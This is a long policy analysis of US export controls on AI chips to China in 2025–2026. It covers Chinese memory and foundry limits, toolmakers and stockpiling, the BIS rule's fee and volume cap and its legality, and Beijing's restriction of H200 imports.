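CXMT has enough capacity for ordinary memory. It should be able to start 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, almost as many as Micron, according to an analysis reported by TweakTown. Its difficulty with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacking and connecting the memory dies without ruining too many. According to SemiAnalysis figures used by Epoch, CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

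Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, identify SMIC's factories, rather than memory, as the tightest limit. By contrast, SemiAnalysis forecast in September 2025 that SMIC would soon stop being the bottleneck for Ascend chips and would have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026.

A rough calculation suggests that memory is a bigger obstacle than SMIC's capacity, at least for Huawei. At a yield of 35%, a wafer provides about 50 working dies for the Ascend 950, enough for 25 chips. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s in the table would then need about 4,000 wafers a month, a small part of SMIC's estimated capacity of 60,000. SMIC's capacity could still be the main obstacle for smaller designers if SMIC serves Huawei first, or for everyone if its real yields and capacity are much lower than these estimates.

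### What the limits did for Chinese toolmakers

The controls gave Chinese toolmakers customers who had previously avoided them. CSIS puts China's public spending on chips since 2014 at about $150 billion. Yet before the controls tightened, Chinese companies supplied only 10–15% of the chip-making equipment that China bought, because factories preferred better foreign tools. Their share reached 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, above the government's target of 30%.

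CSIS reported in 2025 that many American toolmakers were still selling more to China each year, so Chinese toolmakers' rising share must have come from higher sales and not just from falling imports. If China's total spending on tools had stayed the same, the rise from 25% to 35% would have increased their sales by 40% in a single year.

Revenue at Naura, China's largest toolmaker, rose from 9.7 billion yuan in 2021 to 29.8 billion in 2024. But revenue had already grown by about 60% in 2021, before the broad controls of October 2022, and its growth slowed to 35% in 2024. The controls may have prolonged the boom, but they didn't start it.

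Progress has been very uneven across types of tool. Chinese companies now supply 40% of the domestic market for etching and thin-film deposition tools. Naura reportedly supplies 60% of one type of furnace on SMIC's 28-nanometre lines. Naura and other companies are also developing machines to assemble HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*. CSIS thinks most of the gains so far have come from factories making older types of chip, which tolerate weaker tools better.

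China is much further behind in lithography. A secret laboratory in Shenzhen has reportedly built an EUV machine with the help of former ASML engineers and parts from old ASML machines. As of December 2025, it could reportedly produce EUV light but had not made a working chip. Epoch doesn't expect Chinese EUV machines to matter until after 2030. It is also hard to predict from a prototype when a factory could run dozens of these machines all day, which took ASML many years.

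The theory of supply ceilings applies to tools as well as chips. Chinese companies already make decent etching machines and can expand production, so restricting foreign etching machines gives them revenue and practice while withholding relatively little. They cannot make an EUV machine that works in a factory, so the ban on foreign EUV machines has withheld a great deal and so far given Chinese toolmakers few extra sales. Immersion scanners fall somewhere in between. If Chinese versions are close to working, the MATCH Act would guarantee them buyers, but if they are far off, it would mainly hold back SMIC.

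### Stockpiling before each new rule

Because the restrictions were gradual, Chinese factories had time to stock up on tools, as Huawei had with chips. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, when the Dutch licence requirement took effect. ASML said it was largely filling older orders because customers elsewhere had postponed theirs, so the jump was not all stockpiling, though Chinese factories had good reason to accept every machine they could get before the rules changed.

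Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the last few months of 2024, before US controls took effect, according to Epoch. At eight stacks per chip, that is enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. The Chinese HBM that Epoch thinks Huawei can put in its Ascends in 2026 amounts to only about a ninth of that stockpile. The delay in controlling HBM gave China more of it than its own industry is likely to provide for several years.

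Stockpiled tools weaken a restriction for longer than stockpiled parts. Epoch expects Huawei to use up its HBM stockpile in 2026, two years after buying it, but a lithography scanner can print wafers for decades if someone maintains it. @lithos_graphein cites an estimate that the proposed law would require ASML to stop servicing 350 advanced lithography machines. Ending service could lower the ceiling on China's output, which a ban on new sales cannot do, but Chinese engineers might learn to maintain the machines themselves. The 150 days for allies to respond would also give factories time to collect spare parts.

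Chinese companies may now be stocking up on tools that nobody restricts yet. Huawei's logic folding stacks one layer of circuits on another, and the controls don't cover most of the machines that bond the layers. Besi, a Dutch company that makes such machines, earned about 27% of its revenue in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the fourth quarter, according to Epoch. The increase could equally reflect real demand for stacked chips or fear of new rules.

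Governments could announce a ban and apply it the same day instead of tightening restrictions gradually, but this is hard when several of them have to agree, as the Dutch objections to the MATCH Act show. Any assessment of an announced or widely expected tightening should include a temporary increase in sales, followed by a fall.

### How fast the ceiling is rising

Chinese chipmakers seem to be close to their ceiling now. SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and was raising its prices (James 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). Its profit rose 262% from a year earlier, while its revenue rose 36% (Zhang 2026, *China’s SMIC, Hua Hong Post Triple-Digit Profit Gains for Second Quarter*). Profit should grow much faster than sales when a company can raise its prices more easily than its output. In the third quarter, SMIC's revenue reached a record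 $3.19 billion (Ma 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). But these figures cover the whole company, including older types of chip, which were also in short supply.

The ceiling is rising quickly from a low level. Epoch estimates that Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, could make roughly 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and about one million in 2028. Its total output will grow more slowly at first, because Chinese HBM must also replace the foreign stockpile. Huawei has since brought its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, forward by nine months to early 2027, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026). TrendForce reports that the Chinese chip manufacturer Hua Hong and several factories linked to Huawei are also moving into advanced production.

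The ceiling on China's output will stay low for years compared with Nvidia's production. Epoch expects Nvidia to produce nearly 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028, so Huawei's million would be about 1% of Nvidia's total. On very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei could make 12–18 million in 2030, at least thirteen times its 2026 output. SMIC's process will probably remain about half as dense as TSMC's best throughout this period.

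The comparison with Nvidia measures China's lag in AI, but the ceiling limits Chinese producers only if Chinese demand exceeds it. In 2026 they could probably sell many more chips than they can make. Withholding a foreign chip therefore deprives China of almost all of that chip's compute, and the higher prices raise Huawei's and SMIC's profits but add little to their output in the short run. An H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so a million H200s would add more compute than all the Ascends Huawei makes in 2026. McGuire estimates that three million H200s would provide more compute than China could produce in a year until at least 2028 or 2029.

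Higher profits could still help to raise the ceiling on China's output later, but they matter less than they would in an industry short of money, because the Chinese state already pays for much of the expansion. By about 2030, though, Chinese companies may be able to respond to a shortage by making many more chips, and a ban on imports would then do more to help them grow. How soon that happens depends mainly on lithography and memory. Easing the limits on tools while keeping the ban on finished chips would be the worst combination for Washington, because it would give Chinese chipmakers both guaranteed customers and the means to supply them.

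## A fee with a volume cap: US rules on AI chips for China

Because Chinese factories are close to their maximum output, US rules on finished AI chips largely determine how much compute China can add in the next few years. Until 2025 those rules relied mainly on performance thresholds. In April 2025 the US government also restricted the chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with them. Since January 2026 it has been willing to license much better chips, subject to a fee, a volume cap and many other conditions.

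### Thresholds and the chips built to fit them

The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it reached two limits at once: a total processing performance of 4,800 and a link speed of 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia had to get under only one of them, which is why slowing the links was enough. The resulting A800 and H800 did AI calculations about as fast as the chips they replaced. BIS closed this gap in 2023, as Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) recount in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*

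The revised limits covered performance and "performance density" (performance divided by chip area), but not link speed. Without a density limit, sellers could replace one restricted chip with several small ones that each fell below the main threshold. One of the new limits was a performance of 2,400, and Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a performance of about 2,370.

The limits also did not cover memory speed, and the H20 reads its memory faster than the restricted H100 does. Faster memory helps more when a model is answering users than when developers are training it. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank that opposed restricting the H20, called it comparable to the H100. That is fair for memory, but the H20 does arithmetic only about 15% as fast.

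The table gives approximate figures for the main chips.

| Chip | Total processing performance | Memory speed (gigabytes per second) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H800 | 15,800 | 3,350 | Free until the 2023 revision |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,370 | 4,000 | Free until April 2025, then by licence |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Case-by-case licence since January 2026 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Case-by-case licence since January 2026 |
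| Nvidia B300 | 56,000 | 8,000 | Licence, with denial presumed |

In January 2025 the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would also have limited quantities. It gave most countries outside a small group of allies a national quota equal to roughly 50,000 H100s up to 2027. China had no quota because the existing controls still applied to it. The quotas counted total processing performance rather than the number of chips, so a country could not have obtained more computing power by ordering better chips. The Trump administration withdrew the plan in May 2025, just before most companies would have had to comply.

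### The 15% deal and the H200 decision

When the US government restricted the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia expected this to cost $5.5 billion, according to ITIF. Nvidia later recorded a $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20s and purchase commitments. The company had designed the chip for China and had few other customers for it.

In August President Trump agreed to license the H20 and a similar AMD chip in return for 15% of the proceeds. He had first asked for 20%, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia said later that month that no regulation set out the payment (Fortune, 2025), and an official told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the licences did not require it.

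On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the sales. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, estimated that the H200 had almost six times the performance of the H20, according to TechInformed. Dividing the table's figure for the H200 by its figure for the H20 gives nearly seven times.

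Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the best Nvidia chip available in the United States was 23.6 times as powerful as the best one China could buy before the H200 decision, and 3.54 times as powerful after it. The 2022 threshold would have produced the same 3.54-fold gap, because the H800 matched the H200's arithmetic speed, so in that respect the decision undid the tightening of 2023.

### What the January 2026 rule requires

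The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule of 15 January 2026 replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with performance below 21,000, a limit just above the MI325X's level, and memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule did not itself approve any sales. To qualify, a chip must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, and the exporter must certify several things.

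One certificate covers the cap, which limits shipments to China to half of shipments to US customers. The introduction to the rule states the cap in units, while the regulation itself states it in total processing performance. The two measures are equivalent for any single chip model. The period matters more, because the regulation counts everything shipped since the chip first went on sale in the United States.

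The exporter must also certify that the sales will not delay any American order for its advanced chips or take factory capacity away from American users. It must describe the recipient's physical security and name any customers in China, Russia and several other countries who will use the chips remotely.

If the recipient rents out compute, neither it nor its customers may share the weights of a model trained on the chips with anyone the licence application didn't name, unless BIS agrees. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Read literally, the rule seems to forbid a customer from publishing a model for anyone to download, which DeepSeek and other Chinese developers routinely do.

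The earlier thresholds gave Nvidia a reason to design special chips for China. These conditions reverse that incentive, because a chip made only for China would have no American sales and therefore a cap of zero.

The rule covers only direct exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS still presumes denial for data centres that Chinese companies own elsewhere. McGuire argues in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* that this protects American cloud companies from Chinese competitors using American chips, but has the drawback of ensuring that all the chips end up inside China.

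### How many chips the cap allows

*Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, starts from an estimate that Nvidia had sold two million H200s by the end of 2025. If 85% went to American customers, the cap, which is half of those sales, is 850,000. AMD's chip raises the total to the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s. The 85% is the American share of all AI compute outside China, so it is only a guess for the H200. At 70%, the H200 cap would be 700,000. McGuire assumed that about two million had gone to American customers, which makes the cap one million.

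Older chips such as the H100 also fall below the rule's limits, and each has its own cap. CNAS estimates that China could buy the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s if the government approved all eligible models, but expects it to approve only the two subject to the 25% charge.

CNAS described the cap of 890,000 chips as more than twice what Chinese factories would make in 2026, using estimates available in January that put Chinese output at the equivalent of 390,000 H200s. Epoch AI's figures imply output equivalent to 1.1 million. On that basis, filling the cap would raise China's new supply for the year by about 80%.

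This is still a lot of compute. CNAS estimates that it is nearly as much as OpenAI was using worldwide in late 2025, and enough to train models as good as the best American ones at the time. But several Chinese companies would have to share it, and it would equal only about 4% of the computing power that Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2026.

### Why the government collects the fee as a tariff

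Without the compulsory American test, Nvidia could ship H200s straight from Taiwan to China, and customs officials would have nothing to charge.

Two provisions prevent importers from avoiding the charge. Importers can usually reclaim duty on goods they re-export, but the White House's proclamation rules out such refunds, as the law firm Gibson Dunn points out. Importers can also bring goods into a foreign-trade zone, a site that customs law treats as outside the country, and send them abroad without paying duty. But the Bureau of Industry and Security requires the tests to take place in "the customs territory of the United States", which excludes those zones.

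The tariff also covers a narrow range of chips. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) lists two bands. The first, which includes the H200, covers chips with a performance of 14,000 to 17,500 and a memory speed of 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes per second. The second, which includes the MI325X, covers chips with a performance of 20,800 to 21,100 and a memory speed of 5,800 to 6,200 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's newer chips, which American data centres now mostly buy, are too powerful for either band. The tariff therefore leaves out the imports the country depends on most, although the proclamation justifies it partly as a way to reduce American dependence on imported chips.

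### Whether the charge is legal

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, "no fee may be charged in connection with" an application for an export licence. No court appears to have interpreted this ban, according to the Congressional Research Service. The government can argue that the ban does not apply because customs collects the money under a different law and a chip made in America would escape the charge. But "in connection with" is broad wording, and Trump has openly described the payments as the price of permission. "I want [Nvidia] to pay us as a country something," he said of the H20 (Dong 2026, *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*).

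The law behind the tariff, Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. The Supreme Court decided in 1976 that such adjustments can include fees. In February 2026 it ruled that an emergency-powers law did not authorise tariffs, and contrasted that law with Section 232, which does. So the dispute is over whether this tariff adjusts imports. The Congressional Research Service suggests that if the testing requirement exists mainly so that customs can charge the fee, the government may instead be "adjusting imports to impose tariffs".

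The Constitution's Export Clause bans taxes on "Articles exported from any State". The Supreme Court has applied it to taxes on shipping documents and on insurance for exported goods, because they burden exporting. The government may charge exporters for services it provides, but a charge based on the value of the goods is unlikely to qualify. In the government's favour, customs collects the 25% when chips enter the United States, not when they leave.

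Sending the chips through the United States solves one legal problem by giving the government an import to tax, which the 15% deal lacked. But it also strengthens the case that the fee violates the Constitution's Export Clause. The H20 could travel from Taiwan to China without entering the United States, so it was arguably never "exported from any State", whereas the H200 plainly is. Congress could change the ban on licence fees, but it cannot authorise a tax that violates the Export Clause.

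The courts may never rule on the fee. Nvidia and AMD gain from the arrangement and could lose their licences if they challenged it and won. Two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in January 2026, but they asked only for access to its records. Dong argues that others could sue, including cloud companies that lose Chinese customers, American buyers who face longer waits for chips, and even Huawei, as a competitor in China. But a court might strike down the fee and leave the licences in place. Nvidia could then sell to China on better terms, which would not help any of these plaintiffs.

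Another concern, raised by the Progressive Policy Institute, is that a government with a financial interest in approving exports may make worse decisions about security. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, estimates that the charge could raise at most $6.75 billion, or only 0.13% of annual federal revenue. But it could raise far more if the government applied the same terms to newer chips.

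### Who would pay

The IAPS estimate implies a price of about $30,000 per chip and a charge of $7,500, which Nvidia could afford to absorb in full. The company's gross margin is 75%, so if the H200 is typical, each chip costs about $7,500 to make, and Nvidia would still keep about $15,000 after the charge.

Whether it would have to absorb the charge depends on what limits its sales. According to McGuire, Chinese companies had reportedly ordered two million H200s, more than twice the CNAS estimate of the cap. If the cap were the binding limit, the charge would come out of Nvidia's profit without withholding any more chips, as under the tight quota in the invented market. (The tariff also applies to a chip's value on import. This may be lower than the price the Chinese customer pays, in which case the government collects less than 25% of the sale.)

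CNAS points out that making new H200s requires the same TSMC process and type of packaging as Nvidia's better Blackwell chips. Fast memory is scarce too. SK Hynix, the largest supplier, had sold all its output through 2026. Chinese buyers would therefore probably bear more of the charge on new chips than on finished stock.

According to Dong, Nvidia has said it may not be able to pass on "all or any" of the 15% share. The H20 chips it had already written off were a clear example of stock it could not sell elsewhere.

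The H200 would still be a good buy even if Chinese buyers paid the full 25% fee. Using launch prices, Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the B300 provides 5.16 times as much performance per dollar as the H20 and 2.57 times as much as the H200. The fee would raise the second figure to about 3.2, but the H200 would still provide about 60% more performance per dollar than an H20 sold without a fee.

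### What happens when American buyers move on

American customers began switching from the H200 to Blackwell chips in early 2025. The cap is based on all American sales of the H200 since its launch, so it levels off as they stop buying the chip, whereas a cap based on each year's sales would shrink towards zero. IAPS expects the cap to grow at first by 150,000 chips a quarter, but bases this on Nvidia's production in 2024, when sales of the H200's generation peaked. CNAS's assumption that the cap will hardly grow seems more realistic.

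The cap is therefore a one-time allowance of about 850,000 H200s, whether China buys them over one year or five. The fixed annual quota in the earlier example became tighter as demand grew, and this cap tightens faster because it is never renewed. CNAS notes that if American compute continues to triple each year, even the full allowance will soon be small by comparison.

The performance limit becomes stricter in the same way. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that Nvidia's best chips have doubled in speed about every 1.4 years on a common type of AI calculation. At that rate, the 3.54-fold gap would grow to about ninefold in two years.

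Both effects last only as long as the government does not change the rule, and the formula makes the rule easy to extend to other chips. McGuire calculates that applying the 50% cap to Nvidia's GB300 would let China buy 2.5 million of them in 2027, adding more than ten times as much compute as he expected China's own chips to provide that year. Sellers will have good reason to ask for such a change once the H200 allowance runs out or Chinese buyers lose interest in the H200.

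The cap has had little effect so far. Betz reported that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of chips in the quarter before it halted shipments in November 2026. At $30,000 each, that would be only about 80,000 chips.

### The government's case and its critics

The government has said little about how the sales would help the United States. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". According to the rule, the conditions should keep China's advanced computing from exceeding America's and protect supplies for American customers. The rule doesn't discuss Huawei or estimate how many sales Chinese chipmakers would lose.

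Outside supporters make that argument more directly. ITIF (2025) argues that China wants its companies to buy domestic chips even when they are worse, so the American ban had been "achieving exactly what China wanted". However, Huawei can probably sell all the chips it makes, which weakens the argument.

McGuire calls the policy incoherent because its conditions work against its purpose. He argues that if BIS applied the supply condition strictly, it would have to refuse most or all exports, since memory and factory capacity are short everywhere. Applied loosely, the condition would protect nobody. This slightly overstates the problem, because Nvidia could sell finished H200s that American customers no longer want without delaying any American order, though such sales would probably fall well below the cap. The condition also ignores customers in allied countries, whose orders could be delayed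 while Nvidia supplied China.

Enforcement is the more serious weakness. BIS cannot see TSMC's order book, so it has no good way to check a claim that exports divert no capacity. Once the chips are in China, BIS depends on the recipients to keep the military from using them. McGuire notes that the likely buyers include Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. Excluding the armed forces and their known suppliers would not be enough either. CNAS cites research finding that, among companies that had won several AI contracts from the Chinese military, nearly three-quarters were civilian firms with no declared state ownership.

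BIS's main sanction is to refuse further licences. IAPS considers this weak because a company that has already received hundreds of thousands of chips may not need more. The one-time cap weakens the sanction further, because there are fewer future sales to withhold as China approaches the limit. BIS could keep more leverage by approving small batches and checking how recipients use each one before licensing the next. Chips that report their location would help to detect diversion, and CNAS says Nvidia has developed technology that begins to make this possible. However, location reports would not reveal who was using the chips over the internet.

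The rule also binds the government very little. An exporter that meets all the conditions gets a review but isn't guaranteed a licence, and CNAS points out that officials could approve sales above the cap or change the rule at any time. Export rules need no public consultation, so a change can take effect the day it is published. Neither Nvidia nor Huawei can safely assume these limits will last when planning factory orders several years ahead. According to Mayer Brown, Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced a bill in December 2025 that would give Congress 30 days' notice before BIS could license such chips for China.

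## When the buyer's government refuses: China's response to the H200

The US rule allowed Nvidia to offer H200s to China, but the Chinese government decided how many could enter. In 2026 it admitted far fewer than Washington had approved, and in November Nvidia stopped shipping them.

### How a second limit works

Unlike a ban, a partial restriction lets the target government choose whether to accept all the imports on offer, only the ones it wants, or none.

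In the invented market described earlier, suppose domestic producers are already making as many chips as they can, 20,000 a year. Under the exporting government's quota of 65,000 imports, the country uses 85,000 chips a year at $115,000 each. If its own government then admits only 20,000 imports, the country uses 40,000 chips and the price rises to $160,000. Domestic producers' revenue rises by $0.9 billion, from $2.3 billion to $3.2 billion, but they make no extra chips. That $0.9 billion comes from the country's chip buyers, who also get 45,000 fewer chips a year.

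A government may accept what looks like a bad bargain for the sake of later benefits, and this may be such a case. A Chinese chipmaker planning a factory cannot rely on an American ban, because Washington may lift it. Beijing's own import limit is a better guarantee of future customers. The limit also pushes Chinese engineers to write software for Huawei's chips, and the shortage of such software is one of the chips' main weaknesses.

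The government can limit the harm from refusing H200s by choosing which imports to allow. Chinese chips are a poor substitute for Nvidia's in training AI models and a closer one in inference, which means running a finished model. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) summarises a report by The Information that Chinese officials told companies in July they could receive limited numbers of H200s for training, but wanted them to put Chinese processors first for inference. This protects the part of the market where domestic chips are most useful and allows imports where they add the most. By contrast, China asked Washington to guarantee supplies of aircraft parts because it had no airliner engine of its own ready.

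### From approval to the first deliveries

The Chinese government was slow to take up President Trump's December 2025 offer. By the time BIS eased its licensing policy in January, Trump's adviser David Sacks was saying that China was "rejecting" the H200 and outfoxing the American strategy (Roy 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*).

By May 2026, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Companies asked to ship 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). BIS granted these approvals between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months*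 (2026). They included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for the search company Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

The American licensing office, BIS, does not seem to have been the obstacle. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, pressed staff to approve H200 exports faster, sometimes over other departments' objections, according to anonymous sources cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Yet Kessler told Congress on 14 July that the quantity shipped so far was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

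Beijing had begun to relax its position a few days earlier. According to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), companies would have to say how many H200s they wanted and why, and the total might stay below 200,000. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought the aim was to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while China kept working towards self-sufficiency.

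ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing was deciding on imports case by case and that most of each company's American allowance had to stay outside the mainland. It puts the allowances at up to 100,000 chips per company, although the committee's later figures are higher for Tencent. In practice, those chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

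### Chips in Hong Kong

By early November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, two unnamed people told Reuters (via AsiaOne). Another source said several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 in the previous few months. Small numbers had also reached the mainland through intermediaries.

Separately, Nvidia's accounts show that the $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October came from its Hopper generation of chips, which includes the H200. At $30,000 per chip, those sales equal the 80,000 chips estimated earlier, or fewer if Nvidia charged more. Kessler called shipments trivial in mid-July, so most of the year's legal sales up to 25 October were probably made in that quarter.

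| Measure | Number of chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested from BIS, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million | Congressional data, Nvidia and AMD |
| American cap | 890,000 | CNAS estimate, in H200 equivalents |
| Approved by BIS, December 2025 to May 2026 | 879,000 | Congressional data, Nvidia and AMD |
| Waiting in Hong Kong, early November | 600,000 | Two unnamed sources |
| Beijing's possible import limit | Under 200,000 | News report, July |
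| Sold by Nvidia, quarter to 25 October | About 80,000 | Calculated from revenue |

BIS thus approved nearly as many chips as CNAS thought the cap allowed, although the approvals may include weaker models. Nvidia's sales in the quarter were about 9% of the cap and just over 2% of what companies had asked to ship.

The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue. At $30,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times Nvidia's reported licensed sales. Nvidia or its distributors may still own most of the stock, or the sources may have overstated its size. The revenue does fit the smaller figure, which implies a total of 40,000 to 80,000 chips if four to eight companies received 10,000 each.

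Chinese demand was well above these deliveries. By the end of October, sellers in the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, or more than $100,000 per chip with the rest of the server included. That was about three times the price a year earlier. Beijing's limits can explain only part of the increase, because chips and memory were scarce worldwide. Still, a company allowed to import at close to Nvidia's normal price could keep a large scarcity rent, and Beijing chose which companies got that permission.

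Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules. At list prices the order was worth over $35 billion, almost fifteen times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales in the quarter. The cards may not all be delivered, and Beijing could limit them too, but the size of the order suggests that buyers who could not get H200s did not turn only to Huawei.

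### Why Nvidia stopped shipping

On 17 November, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. Kress didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The statement covered only those products, so it did not rule out sales of the RTX cards.

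Beijing's import limits are the simplest explanation. If 600,000 chips were waiting in Hong Kong, they would have lasted almost two years at the latest quarter's sales rate, so Nvidia would have had no reason to send more. Depending on who owns them, some could still enter the mainland without a new shipment from Nvidia.

Other explanations rest mainly on timing. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, resigned as chief executive the week before Nvidia announced the halt. On the day of the announcement, Nvidia introduced a board committee to oversee national security policy and export controls, a day after BIS issued new export rules, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Harvey Jones, the board's new chair, as saying that "national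 security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", but Jones did not give this as the reason for the halt.

Nvidia may also have preferred to use scarce memory and factory capacity for its newer chips. That would explain a decision to make fewer H200s, but not why so many finished ones sat in a warehouse.

Political pressure on the trade grew after the halt. Mast released the licensing data two days later, and *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Congress was moving to tighten the rules. Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, according to *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (ABC News, 2026). Nvidia is not known to have resumed shipments.

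### What Chinese chipmakers gained

Fadilpasic (2026) reports in *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* that Nvidia had almost no share of the Chinese market before the first H200s arrived. James described Chinese chips as cornering the market, but TrendForce had projected a domestic share of only 50% for 2026. These accounts may cover different products or periods, and TrendForce may have assumed more imports than Beijing allowed.

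A rough calculation supports the higher estimates for newly supplied data-centre chips. Chinese companies were expected to make 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If Nvidia supplied 80,000 H200s, domestic producers would have about 93% of the combined total. This excludes smuggled chips, AMD's sales and the RTX cards. If Nvidia delivers a large part of the RTX order, the domestic share will be much lower, particularly by value.

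A high share did not necessarily mean extra sales, because scarce memory and factory capacity, rather than demand, limited Huawei's output. If Beijing had admitted all 600,000 H200s from Hong Kong, Huawei could probably still have sold nearly everything it made, perhaps at lower prices.

SMIC's record revenue, Huawei's higher research spending and Hua Hong's move into advanced production are consistent with a protected market encouraging investment, but they cannot show how much Beijing's limits on the H200 contributed. China had already been paying for the expansion of its chip industry for years. SMIC also earned more from older types of chip, and Huawei's spending rose before the H200 deliveries began.

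The most likely gain for Chinese chipmakers was confidence about future orders. In the spring, Chinese chip designers had reason to fear that hundreds of thousands of H200s would soon arrive. By November they knew that Beijing was willing to keep the chips out even when China's largest technology companies wanted them. The effect on factories and new designs will take several years to appear.

### The argument over dependence

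Huang and Sacks argued that selling chips to China keeps Chinese developers on American technology and takes revenue from Huawei. In April, Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". In early December he still defended licensed sales as a way to preserve American influence and warned that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

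The best evidence for this view is that Chinese officials turned away chips that their leading AI companies badly wanted. They would hardly have done so if they thought imports were harmless to domestic producers. The companies' orders also support this view. They ordered millions of Nvidia products in a year when the government was urging them to buy Chinese ones, so many of them evidently still preferred Nvidia's hardware and software.

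But Beijing was also worried about cybersecurity, according to The Straits Times, and may have wanted a bargaining chip in trade talks. Officials who believe that imports would weaken Huawei could also be mistaken, at least while Huawei is short of supply.

Critics replied that Beijing would support Huawei whatever Washington did, so sales would only give China more compute. At a January hearing, Mast warned that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if it could buy Nvidia's chips freely, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). Expert witnesses doubted that China was about to take the lead, but agreed that more American chips could greatly help its AI developers and armed forces. Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, opposes selling China either powerful chips or the tools to make them. Both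 Huang and Amodei have a commercial interest, since Nvidia would earn money from the sales and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

In April the chairmen of two House committees, Mast and Rick Crawford, said after a classified briefing that controls on chips and tools had strengthened America's advantage. The House Intelligence Committee's *Chairmen Crawford Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (2026) gives none of the evidence, so outsiders cannot check the claim. The events of 2026 support the critics better than the statement does. The United States offered to sell H200s, and Beijing protected Huawei's market anyway. Beijing also tried to limit the H200s it let in to training use, where they would add most to China's capability and take the least business from domestic chips.

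This is a serious problem for the dependence argument. Chip sales can keep a country dependent only if its government allows enough imports, and continues to after domestic chips improve. Beijing can admit H200s during a shortage and stop when Huawei catches up. Huang could fairly answer that Beijing distrusts American suppliers because of years of American restrictions, and might have left the market open without them. The events of 2026 cannot settle whether that is true, but they suggest that reopening sales does not quickly restore the trust lost through earlier restrictions.

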